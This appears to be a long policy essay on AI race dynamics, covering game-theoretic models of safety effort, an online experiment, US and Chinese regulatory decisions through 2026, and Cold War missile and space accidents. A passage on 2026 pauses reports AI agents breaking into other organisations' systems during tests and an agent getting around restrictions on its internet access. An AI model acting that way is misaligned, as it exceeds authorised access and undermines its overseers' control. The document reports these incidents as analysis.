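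It is unclear whether governments share this view. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment although both acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Standard theories of investment predict that they would wait when so much is uncertain. The two governments may think the catastrophe is improbable, or that losing the race would be almost as bad.

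In the same two-team example, both teams would gain at enmity 0.5 if they could bind themselves to total safety. The leader would win without risk, raising its expected utility from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. At enmity 1, the laggard would get nothing with or without the agreement, so it would have no reason to sign. If only the leader committed to total safety, the laggard would win at a safety level of just under 0.8. At enmity 0.5, this would cut the chance of disaster from 60 to about 20 per cent, which would be very good for the rest of the world, but the leader would gain nothing because its expected utility would still be 0.4.

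### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues drew most attention for a result about information. They compared races in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, with races in which each team knows only its own and races in which everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Capabilities range over | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
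|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position doesn't know whether reducing its safety effort will win the race or just make a victory it would have had anyway more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were close to being this ignorant, even of their own capability, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

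Full information can be worse than partial information because close rivals then know that they are close. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is near it. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that two teams are both weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. In the second row of the table, however, full information is safer than partial information, because a team with moderate enmity has little reason to gamble when it knows it is well behind.

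More teams usually mean more danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk at a given level of enmity depends on the gap between the best two, which shrinks as more teams enter. With capabilities from 0 to 1, the gap averages 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, so the average risk at enmity 1 rises from 67 to 83 per cent. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking big risks.

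*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous if it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This matters even in a race between two states, since each contains several companies.

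### When the players are states

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, so a state that is behind may still win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck with a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness. If a state's score is *k*, its chance of winning is *e*^(*mk*) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10, and almost always if *m* is 50. Armstrong's model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

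Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is higher, because a small cut in safety then gives a much better chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capability. In one set of simulations with high enmity, openness was safer when *m* was below about 6, and above that it was safer for each state to know only its own capability. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and a slight cut in safety doesn't settle a close race, so states that know they are close have less reason to make one. It is hard to say whether *m* is high or low for AI. A race to build larger versions of a known design is probably quite decisive, while a race that depends on an idea nobody has had yet probably isn't.

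Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. Physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the Manhattan Project grew until it took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. The history fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have produced secrecy and haste by itself.

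Their other cases have a similar weakness. For example, they explain the missile gap as a race in which the United States acted recklessly because it wrongly thought it was far behind. But building many missiles isn't the same as building them unsafely. These cases show that the model can describe what happened, but not how often it is right.

The model also covers races in which the eventual loser can cause a disaster, for instance by testing dangerous systems during the race. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care and shares the danger from the other's carelessness. Higher enmity makes this worse. Even a state especially keen to avoid disasters, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to be, will lower its standards when its rival is less careful.

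Stafford and colleagues model a different decision, which is whether to deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until it is better understood. Two states gradually learn about the technology and face this choice in each period. A state can also deploy a less powerful version than it is able to build, which is safer because the state understands it better. A state gets 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. The state that is behind has to decide whether to risk deploying what it has now.

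A simplified calculation shows when the laggard will deploy. Suppose the leader is sure to win if the laggard waits. The laggard's crude technology has a 39 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing, in which case the leader wins. Waiting is worth −*e* to the laggard and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.5*e*, so it deploys if its enmity, *e*, is above 0.22. If the technology had only a 9 per cent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, the laggard would deploy only if *e* were above 0.55. A laggard with little chance of winning therefore waits unless it is very hostile. Stafford and colleagues worry most about a laggard that is both capable and hostile. Its recklessness may also push the leader to deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

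This means a close race can be safer than an unequal one, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found close races the most dangerous. The results differ because, in Stafford's model, a laggard that catches up has also learned to use the technology more safely, so it can compete without taking such large risks. In Armstrong's model, catching up only makes the laggard more threatening. Which model fits AI better depends on whether building more capable systems also teaches developers how to control them, which researchers dispute.

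Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because states become more willing to use it. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version available carries a disaster risk of more than about 20 per cent, the two states can settle on holding back. If researchers reduce that risk to just under 17 per cent, both states deploy that version at every stage, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises. Further reductions make the race safer. When enmity is high, reducing the risk is more likely to help from the start, because very hostile states were going to deploy the technology anyway.

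Subsidising the more careful competitor can also backfire. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competitors that split their spending between safety and performance, and examine the effect of making computing power cheaper for one of them. Subsidising a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces the risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. One plausible reason is that the rival responds to stronger competition by spending less on safety, and the subsidised competitor's extra care is too small to make up for it. A government should therefore be fairly sure that a competitor is much more safety-conscious than its rival before subsidising it.

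### Races over many rounds, and people who play them

During a race, a government or company usually makes many decisions about safety and can change its behaviour when it sees what a rival does. The computer scientist The Anh Han has studied such races with evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviours spread when players copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race in which developers choose in every round whether to follow or ignore safety precautions. The first to complete the required steps gets a large prize, and developers who finish together share it.

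The outcome depends on how risky it is to ignore precautions. If the risk is high, safe behaviour is best for the group and also spreads. If it is low, the same is true of unsafe behaviour. In between, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off behaving safely, and this is the only case in which the race itself causes a problem that regulation could solve. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that punishing all unsafe behaviour can do harm in some short races by holding back useful innovation. These results probably apply better to companies than to the United States and China, because the models describe a crowd of developers copying each other's successes, which resembles an industry more than two governments.

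Han and Elias Fernández Domingos also had people play a similar game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each participant ran an imaginary company racing against one other. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2.

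The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. On average, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in both of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

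They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. Being behind made people more likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was that being behind made them slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

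The rules may explain why so many people took risks even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a 10 per cent risk of losing it. That is a much better bet than playing Safe every time and sharing the prize.

A more serious limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the disasters in the other models, and strangers playing for a few pounds may behave differently from officials with a country to protect. The experiment is good evidence that people react to a rival's recklessness, but only weak evidence for the rest of the argument.

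Role-playing exercises resemble the real setting more closely but lack experimental control. In the game Intelligence Rising, players explore how advanced AI might develop. Its facilitators report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that players arrive with very different ideas of how progress might go, and that running the game has moved their own outlook back and forth between pessimism and optimism. Such games can reveal options that a simple model leaves out, but they can't measure how much having a rival changes people's choices.

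### A race without a finishing line

Most of these models end when somebody wins. If a race has no finish line, a state that slows down this year can speed up again next year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of race. Its players are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. The risk generally grows with the gap, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Neither company ever wins the race, but until a disaster happens, each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

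The companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops to let safety research catch up. In between, either can happen, much as in the stag hunt. Suppose that profits grow by 4 per cent a year when both companies race, and that safety research can keep up with half their top speed. Pacing then makes both companies better off only if the danger from racing is roughly equivalent to a constant disaster risk of more than 2 per cent a year. Purely selfish companies might therefore hold back at a risk many people would call small, and they would have more reason to do so if they counted the harm to everyone else.

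This bears on both the risk of a shared catastrophe and the lack of a court to enforce agreements. The companies hold back without a contract because each knows the other can start racing again. Faster safety research helps them hold back, but Fudenberg and Koh found that in some cases racing remains stable even when safety research can almost keep up with development at full speed.

Restraint also depends on how well each side can observe the other. If a company can hide its newest systems until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning restraint more tempting. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high, companies want to stop if their rivals do. But if they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

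Armstrong and colleagues warned that knowing more about a rival can be dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities is dangerous. Both can be right, because the effect of information depends on whether rivals can adjust during the race. In Armstrong's race, each team chooses its safety level once and uses information mainly to judge how desperate the contest is. When states can keep adjusting their speed, they can also use information to notice that a rival has stopped holding back, and the fear of being noticed helps keep both careful.

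This kind of restraint works only while states expect their rivals to be able to respond later. A state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage next year has little reason to fear that its rival will speed up the year after. So the belief that such an advantage is attainable can undo restraint even if the belief is false.

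## Whether rivalry has lowered safety effort so far

Rivalry's effect on safety effort is hard to identify, because nobody can observe how the United States would build AI without competition from China. A case is good evidence only if it meets two conditions. First, a government or developer must have dropped a safety measure or rejected one that it would otherwise have adopted. Second, rivalry between states must have contributed enough that the decision would probably have been different without it.

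The condition about causes is harder to check because other explanations usually fit too. A company may relax its safeguards because it fears another company in the same city. A politician may oppose a rule because he thinks it costs too much, or because his opponents wrote it. If he mentions China, that is weak evidence of his motive, since Americans have used China to argue for almost every AI policy. It is more useful to know whether the worry about China came before the decision, and whether the decision-makers had other reasons that would have been enough on their own.

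| Case | Did a safety measure weaken? | Was rivalry with China a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Yes | Probably not a necessary one |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Partly, through pressure on states | Yes, alongside dislike of regulation |
| Order on testing new models, May to June 2026 | A planned review became shorter | Trump said so, but companies also wanted a shorter review |
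| Trump's remarks, September and November 2026 | He refused new measures | One of several reasons he gave |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | It allows weaker safeguards | Only if the rival is Chinese |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Yes, a promise to pause | Mostly competition between companies |

### What Washington dropped and what it refused

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry, to make companies share safety test results with the government before releasing their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement,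 *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of American "global AI dominance".

This clearly weakened a safety measure, but the evidence that China was the reason is thin. The replacement order doesn't mention China. It cites barriers to innovation and "ideological bias" in AI systems as problems. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) adds that Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership" and that Trump was keeping a promise. Axios (2025) reported that, at the signing, David Sacks spoke of making America "dominate" and "lead the world" in AI, but a president can want that without fearing a particular rival.

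Four days later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a cheap and capable model, Sacks wrote that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released the model on the same day that Trump revoked the order, and Trump had promised the repeal long before. Trump would probably have revoked it even if China had no AI companies, though China made the decision easier to defend afterwards.

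Rivalry is a more prominent motive in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan lowered some kinds of safety effort and supported others. It tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", and it threatens to limit AI funding for states with burdensome laws, as TIME reported. It also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for government tests of whether frontier models endanger national security.

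The pressure on the states grew over the following months. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had already passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing an arms race to China, but it did not become law. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with his policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the cost of complying with many different laws as the reason. A month earlier Trump had warned that China could catch up, but in the same message, IBTimes UK reported, he complained that state rules hurt economic growth and that some states were trying to make AI "woke". Any one of these reasons might have been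 enough for him. States have kept legislating despite the campaign. Illinois, for instance, has adopted a law on auditing AI developers.

The best evidence that rivalry has affected American safety policy comes from May 2026. By then the administration had become more interested in testing. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and bankers and officials worried about how attackers might use such systems. Officials therefore drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one version allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some companies preferred closer to 14.

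On 21 May, Trump called off the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI hours before it was due to take place. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). In early June he signed an order that asks companies for up to 30 days, according to Cameron (*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The White House says in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for AI models.

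Trump mentioned China when he postponed the order, and the review became much shorter. But rivalry was not the only pressure on him, since the companies had wanted a shorter review for their own reasons. According to Exame's *O que explica Trump adiar ordem executiva sobre escrutínio de novas IAs* (2026), four people told Politico that he also delayed the order partly because several chief executives would be absent from the planned ceremony.

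The order's 30 days is less than 90, but more than the administration had asked for when it took office. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* cites a former official who said the draft was meant to allow more thorough testing than the government had done on earlier models. So rivalry may have limited an increase in safety effort without causing an overall decrease. It may even have contributed to the increase, since the White House justified the June order partly by the need to protect the country from adversaries' cyberattacks. Fear of a rival's hackers gives a government good reason to find out what new models can do, but less reason to test whether a model would escape its developers' control.

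Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 are weaker evidence. After Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes both statements and his plea not to "kill the Golden Goose", meaning the AI industry. The same day he called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Vice President JD Vance spoke of an arms race with China but also said that companies begging for regulation looked to him like a Trojan horse. Sacks suspected these companies of wanting rules that would keep out newer competitors.

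The administration had at least four reasons to refuse new rules: fear of China, the economy, disbelief in the danger and suspicion of the companies. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax could oppose rules against it even if there were no rival. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" and that his country would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). This was a refusal to be bound by other countries, which American governments have often expressed on subjects unrelated to China. Meanwhile, his Treasury secretary was preparing to talk with Chinese officials about standards for testing advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

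### Promises that depend on competitors

Frontier developers publish policies on how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

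OpenAI's clause resembles the undercutting in Armstrong's model, but there is a reasonable argument for it. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to help protects people less than it did before. But this argument covers only misuse. If the danger is that developers lose control of a system, a second careless developer adds to the risk, so the first one's carelessness doesn't justify the second's. The clause is also only a permission, so it would be evidence of corner-cutting only if OpenAI used it, and the rival that prompted this could just as easily be American as Chinese.

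Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company could not make its models adequately safe. The new version dropped the pledge and openly tied any pause to the company's position in the race. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

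However, this race is mainly between companies. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and the new policy would have much the same effect if there were no Chinese AI industry. The company's worry about American competitors is enough to explain the change, although Amodei also worries about China. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries.

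Rivalry between states could still have lowered safety effort indirectly. A company has much less to fear from pausing if its government makes its competitors pause too. If fear of China keeps the US government from imposing a common rule, it also keeps companies in the situation that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. This effect matters less if Trump would have refused such a rule anyway, and his other reasons for refusing new rules suggest that he might have.

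### The pauses of 2026

Competition has not always overridden caution at the leading AI companies. In 2026, the two companies whose policies had become more flexible both voluntarily stopped some of their work. That summer, OpenAI found that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into another company's computers during a security test. It then paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

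In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. After Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems during tests, the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

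These decisions meant losing money and time, and they are the best evidence against the view that developers in a race can't stop. They fit the model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which a leader stops to let safety research catch up once the danger is high enough. They also show that Anthropic gave up an obligation to pause but remained willing to pause voluntarily.

But the companies stopped after something had gone wrong, so we can infer little from the pauses about how carefully they had tested beforehand. Most of the pauses were short, and because both companies had similar trouble at about the same time, neither fell far behind the other. They also had selfish reasons for caution. Sacks pointed out in September that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face "massive product-liability exposure". Fear of lawsuits can protect the public, but it works best against harms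 whose victims can still sue afterwards.

Amodei did not think voluntary pauses were enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September, he asked companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman agreed, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". People who run companies in the race have now said publicly that it is making them go too fast. They are in a position to know, but they also have an interest in rules that their smaller competitors might struggle to meet.

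### Whether both sides lose by deregulating

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that relaxing safety rules for the sake of national security, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", defeats its own purpose. Its supporters believe that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than any oversight could. For that to be true, extra speed must produce a lasting lead, oversight must slow developers enough to matter, and the benefits of being first must outweigh the new dangers of hasty deployment.

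Abiri thinks all three beliefs are false. In his view, a country that deregulates gets a few months' lead and dangerous systems with weak safeguards. Rivals and criminals soon have the same abilities, which they can use for propaganda, cyberattacks and eventually biological weapons. If both countries keep deregulating until they build AGI, each is likely to deploy systems that it can't control. Both end up less secure than if both had kept their rules, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. He also claims that deregulation doesn't benefit even a country that does it alone.

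There is good evidence that leads have been short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. These figures are now old for such a fast-moving field, and the Chatbot Arena comparison covers only released models.

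Abiri's evidence that oversight causes little delay is weaker. After a 1992 law gave the US drug regulator more money and fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. But both examples compare fast regulation with slow regulation, rather than with no regulation. Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive, and mentions an estimate that the banking law passed after the financial crisis raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. So the evidence shows that the design of a rule matters a great deal, but not that safety requirements can be met without delay or expense.

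The usual reply to Abiri is that if America regulates and China doesn't, America loses time without preventing the danger. Sacks made this point when he said China would "obviously" not have imposed anything like Biden's order on itself.

This is at least partly wrong about China. Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. Baidu, one of the largest, held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators examined it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the rules "quite heavy-handed". But the rules don't necessarily address the dangers discussed here. Chinese models must reflect "core socialist values", and checking what a chatbot will write about the Communist Party doesn't test whether anyone can control it.

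China may also have weakened its own rules to compete. The draft of the 2023 measures would have required a licence for every service and made companies guarantee that their systems' output was true. The final version dropped both requirements, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 services. Abiri sees Beijing making the same sacrifice as Washington, in a narrower form. Angela Huyue Zhang, another legal scholar, thinks lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. But Beijing makes its decisions in private, as Abiri concedes, so its motives are even harder to establish than Trump's. It may have dropped the accuracy requirement because no company could meet it.

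The reply also treats all rules alike. It is a serious objection to a one-sided halt but a poor one to most testing. If an American law makes developers protect their models from theft and test whether the models would help a terrorist make a pathogen, Americans are safer whatever China does. But if only one country bans models above a certain size, it gives up useful abilities while its rival goes on creating the danger. Biden's order called for test results, and the draft that Trump postponed called for early access. Neither limited what companies could build, so the reply justifies little of what Washington has dropped or shortened. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may answer that even 90 days could decide the race.

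A better objection to Abiri comes from his own evidence. If rivals catch up within months, careful American testing keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals only until somebody less careful releases a similar model. The testing still helps, since defenders can use those months to repair software or stockpile vaccines, but it helps less than Abiri suggests unless other countries test their models too.

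### Accidents in the missile and space races

The Cold War offers clearer examples of shortened safety checks, because the archives are open and the results were visible. Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes one in the Soviet Union. In October 1960 engineers were preparing the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile that was meant to help make Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet rockets true. Faults appeared after they had fuelled it. Draining the fuel before making repairs would have been safer, but it would have caused a long delay. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had crews repair the fuelled missile on the pad and sat nearby to hurry them. An engine ignited by accident, and the explosion killed him and dozens of others.

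In April 1967 the Soviet Union launched the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov in a new spacecraft, the Soyuz, although all three earlier uncrewed launches had gone badly. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, and in that time the Americans had sent up ten crews. The capsule's parachute failed, and Komarov died on impact.

In both cases skilled people knew about a hazard and went ahead. Competition with the United States was a large part of the reason, but Soviet leaders also liked to have successes ready for political anniversaries, and the design bureaus that built the rockets competed with each other for money and favour, somewhat as AI companies do now. People remember these cases because they ended badly, so we can learn from them that rivalry can shorten safety checks, but not how often it does.

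After three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crew until October 1968. The Soviet Union also waited until that month to fly another cosmonaut. Both sides stopped flying crews for about a year and a half at the height of the race to the Moon, and the Americans still landed there first, which is encouraging up to a point. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 were similar, in that accidents made competitors stop to fix what had gone wrong. But the missile and the spacecraft killed people who worked on them or flew in them, and the surviving engineers could study the wreckage and try again. Losing control of a very capable AI system might harm people far from the laboratory and leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

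## Securitised industries and the open trading order

A government that thinks it is in a race may also stop trading with its rival in anything that could help the rival catch up. The rival can do the same, and other countries may then have to choose a side. The liberal economic order, a system of rules and habits, has kept trade, investment and research largely open between states for decades. Competition over AI could help break up this order if governments treat AI as a matter of survival, their restrictions provoke retaliation, and the damage spreads well beyond AI.

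### What it means to securitise an industry

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with standing, usually a leader or an official, claims that something people value faces a threat to its survival. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify emergency measures that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or rule by decree. A claim that the audience does not accept is only a "securitising move". Securitisation does not require the measures to follow at once, but enough people must accept the claim to make them possible.

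For example, a minister might tell parliament that foreigners could starve the country by buying its seed companies. She has securitised seeds if the members accept this and let her seize the companies without a hearing, but not if they dismiss it. Buzan and his co-authors thought that ordinary politics usually handles an issue better, because talk of survival cuts short debate about a measure's drawbacks and whether something milder would work.

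Securitisation has an unrelated meaning in finance, where banks bundle mortgages into investments they can sell. In the sense used here, it also differs from industrial policy. Congress was engaged in normal politics when it debated and approved about $52 billion for American chipmaking in 2022, even though many members mentioned China. Military use of a technology isn't securitisation either, because an army can buy AI-guided drones without anyone restricting civilian trade.

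A limit on chip sales is a harder case, because the threat may be real. Chinese weapons designers could certainly use advanced chips. But in this theory a true claim can still securitise an issue, because the theory describes how a government handles the issue and leaves open whether the government is right. Britain faced a real threat to its survival in 1940, and its government used that threat to justify interning thousands of German and Austrian refugees from the Nazis. Rita Floyd proposes a separate moral test in *The Morality of Security* (2019). Roughly, securitisation is justified only if the threat is real, the thing under threat deserves protection, and the measures are likely to do more good than harm.

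American chip controls fit the description only partly. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, then Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That is a claim about advantage more than survival. When Biden's officials tightened the controls in December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued statements about China's military modernisation and threats to national security.

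Most of Congress accepted such claims, but it had already passed a law in 2018 that exempts the department's export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public before making a rule. When the bureau tightened the controls again in November 2026, the new rule took effect on the day of publication, and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards. No official had to declare an emergency, because Congress had made the exceptional procedure permanent. Buzan and his co-authors call this kind of securitisation institutionalised.

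### What makes an asset strategic

Many lobbyists call their industry strategic, and almost any industry can be described that way. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe propose checking such claims by multiplying three factors: how important the asset is, how large its externalities are, and how far those externalities help one country at another's expense. An externality is an effect on other people that buyers and sellers ignore when they agree on a price. An asset that scores zero on any factor therefore isn't strategic, however high it scores on the others.

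Wheat is very important, but many countries sell it and traders already have good reasons to keep supplies flowing, so a government usually has little to correct. Vaccines have large unpriced benefits, since each vaccinated person protects others, but those benefits reach people in every country. A chip sale to a Chinese laboratory may be different, because if the laboratory uses the chip to build hacking tools for the Chinese army, the harm falls on Americans and neither Nvidia nor its customer pays for it.

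Ding and Dafoe distinguish three sources of such effects. Some industries, such as jet engines, reward whoever gets ahead early, because experience and scale make it hard for others to enter. Some technologies, such as railways, benefit so many other industries that their owners can't collect the full value. Foreign governments can easily cut off some supplies, and each company that buys them spends too little on protecting the country against a cutoff.

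Here is how their factors might apply to the main inputs and products of frontier AI:

| Asset | Importance | Effects the market does not price | Rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very high | Sellers ignore military uses, and buyers neglect the risk of a cut-off | High, since supply is limited |
| Models | High | Developers do not pay for all the harm from misuse | High for a closed model with dangerous abilities, low for one that anybody can download |
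| Data | High in total, low for most single collections | Usually small, except for such things as military or genetic records | Mostly low, since many can use the same data |
| Talent | Very high | Companies train too few people because other companies can hire them away | High, but people can choose where to live |

Chips are the strongest candidate for government control. Talent may be just as important, but controlling it can easily backfire. In 1950 the American government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. The research group MacroPolo found that 47 per cent of the top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and many of them worked in the United States. If American officials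 treat these researchers as a security risk, some may take their skills to China.

The case for controlling a model depends on whether others can get a similar one. An export ban achieves nothing once the developer lets anybody download the model, and a ban on a closed model loses most of its value when a comparable open one appears.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and a state can deny to others. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how ordinary commerce creates them. Companies save money by using the same banks, cables and suppliers as everyone else, so networks grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can spy on the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the network. In 2012, for instance, the European Union had Iranian banks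 disconnected from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments.

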